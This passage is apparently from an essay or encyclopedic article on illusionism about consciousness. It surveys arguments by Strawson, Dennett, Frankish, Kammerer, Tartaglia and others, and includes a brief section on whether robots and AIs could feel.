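Balog also worries that belief in illusionism would make people care less about each other. She cites a study in which the more capable of experience people thought a creature was, the more they wanted to avoid harming it. This finding would count against illusionism only if illusionists thought others less capable of experience, and Balog offers no evidence that they do.

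### Piotr and his zombie twin

Kammerer raised a harder version of the moral problem in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019). He asks readers to imagine Piotr, who really has phenomenal properties. Every night Piotr wakes up and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. He then goes back to sleep, and by morning he has forgotten the pain, which leaves no trace, even an unconscious one. Piotr's hour still seems terrible, even without the other things that might make pain bad, such as traumatic memories. Kammerer concludes that phenomenal pain would be bad in itself if it existed. Illusionists can agree, because this conclusion doesn't imply that phenomenal pain exists.

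Piotr also has a zombie twin, who is physically and functionally just like him but has no phenomenal properties. Kammerer accepts that the twin's state is bad too. But Piotr's pain has a source of badness that the twin's lacks, so it would be an "amazing coincidence" if both were bad to exactly the same degree. If illusionism is true, everyone is like the twin, and we may have to revise our view of how bad pain is.

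Frankish replies that, to imagine Piotr's pain, he recalls the worst pain he has ever had, imagines something as bad or worse, and tells himself that it is irreducibly subjective. But if illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a complex functional state, so he is imagining Piotr in the same kind of state as the twin and adding a theoretical interpretation that doesn't make the pain any worse. The twin's pain seems milder only because we imagine it as a sketchy list of desires and judgments. If we could imagine the functional state in all its detail, it would be trivially true, and no coincidence, that the two pains are equally bad.

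Kammerer could object that we are supposed to imagine pain that really is phenomenal. Frankish answers that Piotr and his twin would have all the same introspective representations, so Piotr couldn't detect the difference. Frankish says he has no idea whether it would be worse for Piotr to know his pain by direct acquaintance, without any representation, since on Frankish's view nobody has ever been acquainted with anything in that way.

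Frankish then argues that if phenomenal pain is separate from all functional processes, imagining it on its own means taking away every reaction, not just the movements and memories that Kammerer removes. Piotr must not be tense or afraid, want relief, or even believe that he is in pain. His condition would be psychologically identical to being in no pain, and yet excruciating. Frankish doubts that he can imagine this, and says that the reverse case, with all the reactions and no phenomenal properties, seems worse to him.

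Frankish's first reply assumes that illusionism is true. That is fair, because Kammerer is asking what would follow if it were, but the reply gives Strawson no reason to accept illusionism. The second reply doesn't need that assumption, though a realist can answer that fear and distress have a felt side too. Taking away only their functional side would leave Piotr feeling terrified and wretched, which is not much like being free of pain. But it is hard to make sense of someone who feels all this and neither minds it nor believes it is happening. Frankish also notes that Kammerer never says phenomenal pain is irreducibly subjective, so Kammerer may have a less extreme case in mind.

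### Robots, animals and AIs

Neither philosopher says much about machines. Strawson mentions a few artificial intelligence specialists among those who deny consciousness. In a passage of the March essay that Dennett quotes, he hopes that the Denial won't convince "some future information technologist or roboticist who has great power over our lives". Dennett took Strawson to fear that people would stop caring about suffering, and compared this to the Christian fear that society would collapse if people stopped believing in the immortal soul.

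Frankish predicted in 2016 that humanoid robots would give people conflicting intuitions. The robots would seem conscious when people interacted with them, but not when people thought about how they work. He suggested that this conflict might lead people to revise the concept of consciousness. In a 2022 article that Clark quotes, he wrote that people aren't unfeeling machines, but that "suitably complex machines could feel".

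By 2024 Frankish was presenting this as an advantage of illusionism. He says people have no idea whether AIs, insects or possible aliens are conscious. If consciousness is irreducibly subjective, he argues, no experiment could settle the matter, because researchers could study only a being's behavior and inner workings and would have to guess whether any feeling accompanied them. Illusionists think there is nothing further to guess at. On their view, researchers could record how a being responds to a standard range of stimuli and compare its profile with those of others, without looking for a sharp line between conscious and unconscious beings. They would then ask how we should care about the being rather than whether we should.

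Frankish admits that such research can't tell us how much weight to give another creature's suffering. The research alone also can't determine which patterns of reaction should count as suffering when a machine's reactions differ greatly from a dog's. Strawson would say that it leaves out whether anything hurts. But a roboticist who accepted Frankish's view would still believe that people suffer, and would have to take seriously the possibility that some robots do too.

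## Does calling consciousness an illusion refute itself?

Strawson thinks illusionism contradicts itself, even if illusionists can keep using words like "pain". He argues that anyone who calls experience an illusion admits that it exists, because having an illusion is an experience. Philosophers often conflate this argument with the arguments that people are certain of their own experience, that science gets its evidence from experience, and that nobody could think without it. These arguments have different premises, so an illusionist could answer one and still be refuted by another.

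### Is an illusion of pain a pain?

In The New York Review of Books, Strawson asks readers to suppose that a hypnotist has made them feel intense pain. He argues that the lack of an injury would not make the pain illusory, because to seem to feel pain is to be in pain, which leaves no gap between how things seem and how they are. In the 2019 paper, he adds that if a hypnotized man is doubled up on the ground, believing that someone has shot him in the stomach or murdered his children, we have a moral reason to end the hypnosis, because his experience is real and awful.

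Against illusionism, the argument comes to this:

1. If illusionism is true, experiences seem to have phenomenal properties, but nothing has them.
2. An experience can't seem to have a phenomenal property unless something really has one.
3. So illusionism is false.

In Strawson's own version of the argument, deniers claim that conscious experience itself only seems to exist. Dennett objected that they instead claim that people seem to be directly acquainted with special properties of their experience, and that this apparent acquaintance is a philosopher's illusion. The argument above allows for that correction, so whether it succeeds depends entirely on line 2.

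Line 2 is true if "seeming" to have a painful experience means having an experience with the same felt quality as a painful one, and Frankish accepts this. But he says illusionists mean that people represent themselves as having an experience with a felt quality, and react and form beliefs accordingly. In that sense line 2 looks false, because people can represent things that aren't there. Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, marks the two senses with prefixes, "ph-" for phenomenal and "e-" for epistemic. Illusionists can then say without contradiction that red e-appears to ph-appear, meaning that people are disposed to judge that a felt redness is present to them.

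The example of the hypnotized man doesn't help anyone choose between these senses. He is terrified and desperate for it to stop, so he has everything Frankish counts as pain. Illusionists don't think pain without an injury is illusory, and they can agree that someone should end the hypnosis. Strawson needs a case where both sides can see that the reactions and beliefs aren't enough and that a felt quality must be there too. It is hard to see how any example could show this, since the two sides disagree about whether pain requires a felt quality. The example of the murdered children even favors the illusionist slightly, because the man's grief is real although the murders never happened.

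Dennett put the illusionist's reply more bluntly. In 1991 he allowed that people really do seem to have qualia, but in a 2007 paper he wrote that there are "no real seemings". According to that paper, people's judgments are about the qualities of their experiences in the way that novels are about their characters. Rabbit Angstrom, the hero of several John Updike novels, seems like a real person but isn't. Strawson, answering Dennett in April 2018, quotes the 2007 remark and presents it as a change of position. It could also be a clarification, since Dennett still thinks that people make the judgments and denies only that an inner appearance lies behind them.

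Tartaglia objects in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that thinking about a fictional character feels like something. Readers can easily accept that Sherlock Holmes doesn't exist because nobody is questioning their own thoughts and mental images. Illusionists say that the felt qualities of these thoughts and images are fictional too, so they need another account of what happens when something seems to be there. Jesse Prinz raised a similar problem. If the seemings have felt qualities, illusionists haven't eliminated such qualities, and if they are just beliefs, they are too coarse to explain the richness of experience. Frankish replied that some representations may be finer-grained than beliefs but have no felt quality, perhaps because they draw on the senses' own detailed representations. He admitted that this was hand-waving. Derk Pereboom, another contributor to the 2016 journal issue,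 would concede that the illusion itself seems to have a felt quality, and treat that as a further misrepresentation. Frankish thinks this is coherent and that the series of misrepresentations needn't go on for ever, because people can introspect their own introspection only so far.

An illusion also needs someone to be fooled by it, which can seem to require a conscious observer. Frankish says that the person as a whole is fooled. On his view, there is no viewer inside the head, because once the brain has represented a pain as having a felt awfulness, many unintelligent subsystems each handle part of the reaction.

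Beghetto concludes that realists who rely on line 2 beg the question, because they assume the phenomenal sense of "seem". Strawson has more or less conceded this, since he agreed with Rey that any defence of experience against a denier begs the question. But to show that a view refutes itself, a critic should need only premises that its supporters accept. If every defence of realism assumes something that illusionists reject, Strawson may still be right that illusionism is false, but he hasn't shown that it refutes itself.

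Beghetto goes further and suggests that a stalemate favours illusionism, which Dennett considers the default theory. Strawson would be unlikely to accept a theory as the default if it denies what he thinks people know best.

### How much are people certain of?

Strawson also argues from certainty, with the slogan "The having is the knowing." If people know the felt character of their pains just by having them, then illusionism is false, because illusionists hold that pains have no such character. Illusionists would then be denying something they themselves know, although this wouldn't make their view strictly self-refuting.

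Dennett answers with his comparison to cancer patients, who know how their illness seems to them but not what it fundamentally is. This isn't quite fair to Strawson, who agrees that people learn nothing about their neurons from being in pain, and claims only that they learn how the pain feels. He thinks that a pain, considered as a feeling, has no nature apart from how it seems, whereas a tumour does. The comparison can therefore persuade only people who already think that a pain can differ from how it seems.

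A child with a grazed knee can be as certain as anyone that it hurts. It is much less clear whether she is certain that no third-person description could capture the hurting, since that is a claim about every possible description. Illusionists accept that it hurts, so to refute them Strawson has to say that she is directly acquainted with an intrinsic quality of her pain. But she can be certain that her knee hurts without being certain of that.

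Frankish argues that the certainty Strawson wants would be useless. Causal processes can go wrong, so if people can't be mistaken about their felt qualities, their access to them can't be causal. But to report a pain, remember it or even think about it, they have to represent it, and representations can be wrong, so the certainty wouldn't extend to their thoughts. Goff (2016), in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, replies that acquaintance is itself a way of representing something. He adds that realists don't need certainty. People reasonably believe in tables because of what they see, although they could be misperceiving, and they can believe in felt qualities because of what they introspect. Frankish says he is happy to debate on those terms. Strawson can't easily accept them, because he calls experience the only general thing whose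 existence we know for certain.

Change blindness is an awkward case for realists. People often fail to notice that part of a picture keeps changing colour if something briefly masks the picture between changes. Dennett asks whether the felt colour changes each time. If it does, people's felt qualities can change without their knowing. If it changes only when they notice, felt colours seem to be products of their judgments. Strawson leaves room for unnoticed felt qualities by writing that people are acquainted with experience "at least in certain fundamental respects". He explains in a note that he needs this qualification if an experience can have felt features that the person isn't aware of. The qualification is sensible, but it weakens the slogan. If people can have a felt quality without knowing it, a critic can ask why they couldn't also believe in one that they don't have.

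Anna Giustina has tried to defend infallibility by describing a "primitive" kind of introspection that gives people knowledge of felt qualities by acquaintance. Beghetto thinks that, depending on how "infallible" is read, either illusionism remains a coherent possibility or primitive introspection no longer counts as a source of infallible knowledge.

### The Intellect and the Senses

The argument from evidence goes back to Democritus, the Greek materialist, who imagined a conversation between the Intellect and the Senses. The Intellect says that colour, sweetness and bitterness only seem to exist, and that only atoms and the void really do. The Senses answer that the Intellect gets its evidence from them, so "Your victory is your defeat." Strawson complains that people sometimes quote only the Intellect's half, as if Democritus had been an early denier. He thinks the Intellect probably means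 that sweetness is a quality of our experience and not of strawberries, which assumes that experience exists. Either way, he finds the Senses' answer decisive.

In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia, himself an illusionist, turns a similar argument against physicalist illusionists. He argues that people worked out physics on the basis of conscious experience. If their judgments about experience are completely unreliable, they should lose confidence in physics, just as Egyptologists would be in trouble if a book central to a thousand years of their subject turned out to be worthless. They should also lose confidence in physicalist illusionism, because it relies on the physical picture of the world.

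Frankish replies that only the phenomenal aspect of experience is illusory. He may be right that he is looking at a red postbox, where "red" refers to a property of its surface, but wrong that his experience has a reddish feel. Evolution has shaped perception to keep track of objects such as postboxes, and scientists have always used some experiences to correct others. For example, someone can use a ruler to find that two lines that look unequal are the same length, even though reading the ruler also relies on vision.

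Tartaglia anticipated this reply in a note, where he says that people are aware of their experiences, and can reason from them, only because of what realists call their phenomenal aspects. If so, Frankish can't discard the reddish feel and keep the evidence about the postbox. But an illusionist has no reason to accept Tartaglia's claim. An astronomer needs accurate information from her eyes about where a planet is, but she can be wrong about the nature of seeing. The Senses would win against someone who said that the senses give no information about the world, but illusionists don't say that.

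Tartaglia also objects that illusionism leaves people with no reason for their judgments about felt qualities. When he closes his eyes and seems to see a vivid patch of red, an illusionist can explain what causes him to say so, but must also say that Tartaglia has no evidence for it. He compares the urge to make such judgments to Tourette's syndrome. Illusionists can accept that these judgments lack reasons, since they think the judgments are false, but that is an uncomfortable thing to say about beliefs people hold so firmly.

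### Could anyone believe it?

Goff mentions another argument, which would be the most damaging if it worked. Illusionists say that people have false beliefs about felt qualities. A growing number of philosophers hold that beliefs and other mental representations are forms of phenomenal consciousness, or directly consist of it. If they are right, illusionists contradict themselves by accepting that people have beliefs while denying that phenomenal consciousness exists. It would also follow that nobody could believe illusionism if it were true. Illusionists can't answer this argument by distinguishing senses of "seem", because they explain seeming in terms of representation and belief.

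Goff thinks there are strong reasons to accept this view of thought, but he doesn't give them in his article. He says most analytic philosophers reject it, and he grants Frankish the opposite assumption for the sake of argument. He also names Strawson among the few twentieth-century philosophers who disagreed with the majority, so it is a little surprising that Strawson doesn't use the argument in the March essay.

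Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, which is one reason to doubt that thought depends on feeling. Those who think it does could answer that this counts as a belief only because of its links to conscious thoughts. Illusionists still have to explain how a brain state can be about anything without depending on feelings. Frankish suggests that what a concept is about depends on its role in the mind, including its connections to other concepts, the senses and action. The theory is controversial and he only sketches it, but illusionists contradict themselves only if every theory of this kind is wrong.

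### How the brain might produce the belief

To explain why people believe in felt qualities, Frankish starts from the fact that every stimulus sets off a huge number of changes in the brain. A wasp sting, for example, affects what a person attends to, expects, wants and fears, and this pattern of reactions reflects the sting's significance for them. Reflective, social creatures would benefit from information about their own patterns of reaction, because they could then deliberately seek out or avoid what causes them, and talk about it. He suspects that this is why the brain came to model its own reactions in simplified form. The models feed into higher-level thinking, and people take the sting to have produced an inner quality that is awful in itself. He borrows Dennett's comparison with a computer desktop, where someone can drag a file into a folder without knowing what the machine is doing.

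The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a related theory, in which the brain builds a sketchy model of its own attention. He dislikes the word "illusion" because he thinks consciousness is a useful caricature of something real. Frankish agreed that the caricature needn't be a fault, but said that people go wrong when they judge from it that they are acquainted with an inner world of intrinsic qualities.

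No step in Frankish's account requires a felt quality, so the account doesn't refute itself, though it may not explain enough. It may explain why a pain seems simple and hard to describe, but it is less clear why a rough model of one's reactions should seem like a feeling rather than just some inner state. Frankish himself made a similar point against other physicalists in 2016, saying that if people thought of an experience as a bare something they could detect in themselves, they would have no trouble believing it was physical. One possibility he offered was that people combine an ability to recognize their own states with a general theory that such states are simple, intrinsic and immediately known. They would be like a gullible guest at a séance who talks about "that kind of ectoplasm". He left open whether people are born with the theory, learn it from others or make it up themselves.

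If an account like this succeeded, it might also give people a reason to distrust their belief. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning UFOs, then their belief is no evidence that UFOs exist. Frankish takes the corresponding argument about consciousness from Chalmers, who acknowledges its force but doesn't endorse it. The argument works best against dualists, whereas Strawson can deny that a full explanation would leave out felt qualities, because he thinks they are part of the brain processes that cause the belief.

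### Why illusionism sounds absurd

People can usually understand an illusion once someone explains it. For example, they easily grasp that a straight stick can look bent in water. Kammerer points out that the supposed illusion of consciousness is different, because people struggle even to understand how they could seem to have experience while lacking it.

As Frankish summarizes his explanation, introspection relies on an inborn theory of the mind. According to this theory, someone has an illusion of a thing when their mind is affected exactly as it would be if they were perceiving the thing correctly, but the thing isn't there. A person can have an illusion of a stick in this sense. But nobody can correctly perceive a pain of their own that they don't have, so to be affected exactly as if they were perceiving one, they must have one. An illusion of pain would therefore require the pain to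 be both there and not there.

Kammerer thinks the contradiction comes from the everyday concept of illusion, and that illusionists need a technical one. Frankish gives an example, in which an illusion is a false representation that the mind regularly produces in certain circumstances and that persists whatever the person believes. If Kammerer is right, illusionism would sound absurd even if it were true, so the apparent absurdity is weak evidence against it. Frankish admits that this doesn't show illusionism is true. A realist could agree that people have the inborn theory and add that the theory is correct about pain.

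### Is realism incoherent instead?

Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, turns the charge around by arguing that phenomenal realism is incoherent. He first supposes that people can be wrong about how their experiences feel. He imagines a chamber that can put someone in agony that they are aware of only as intense pleasure, or in pleasure that they are aware of only as agony. He expects that anyone choosing a setting would care only about what they would be aware of. The agony behind the pleasant awareness would make no difference to what it was like for them, so it wouldn't count as agony. He argues that realists can't drop this hidden agony and keep the awareness, because the awareness then wouldn't be of anything. Strawson could accept most of this, since he also denies that a pain can differ from how it seems.

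Shabasson then supposes that people can't be wrong, so anyone who has an experience must know that it is one. He thinks this knowledge would be essential to experience, so any definition of "experience" would have to mention it and would therefore be circular. He compares this to defining a cow as something that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. To check whether Wendy is a cow, we would have to check whether Charles knows that she is, but to do that we would first have to check whether she is a cow.

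This part is less convincing. Even if Prince Charles could never fail to recognize a cow, we could still define cows without mentioning him. Similarly, a realist can say that people always know their own experiences without including that knowledge in the definition, and Strawson explains what experience is mainly by giving examples. But his slogan makes this defense harder. If having an experience just is knowing it, the knowledge seems to be part of what an experience is, and he should be able to say what it is knowledge of. Shabasson concludes only that illusionism is probably true, because he can't rule out a coherent account of experience that humans aren't clever enough to understand.
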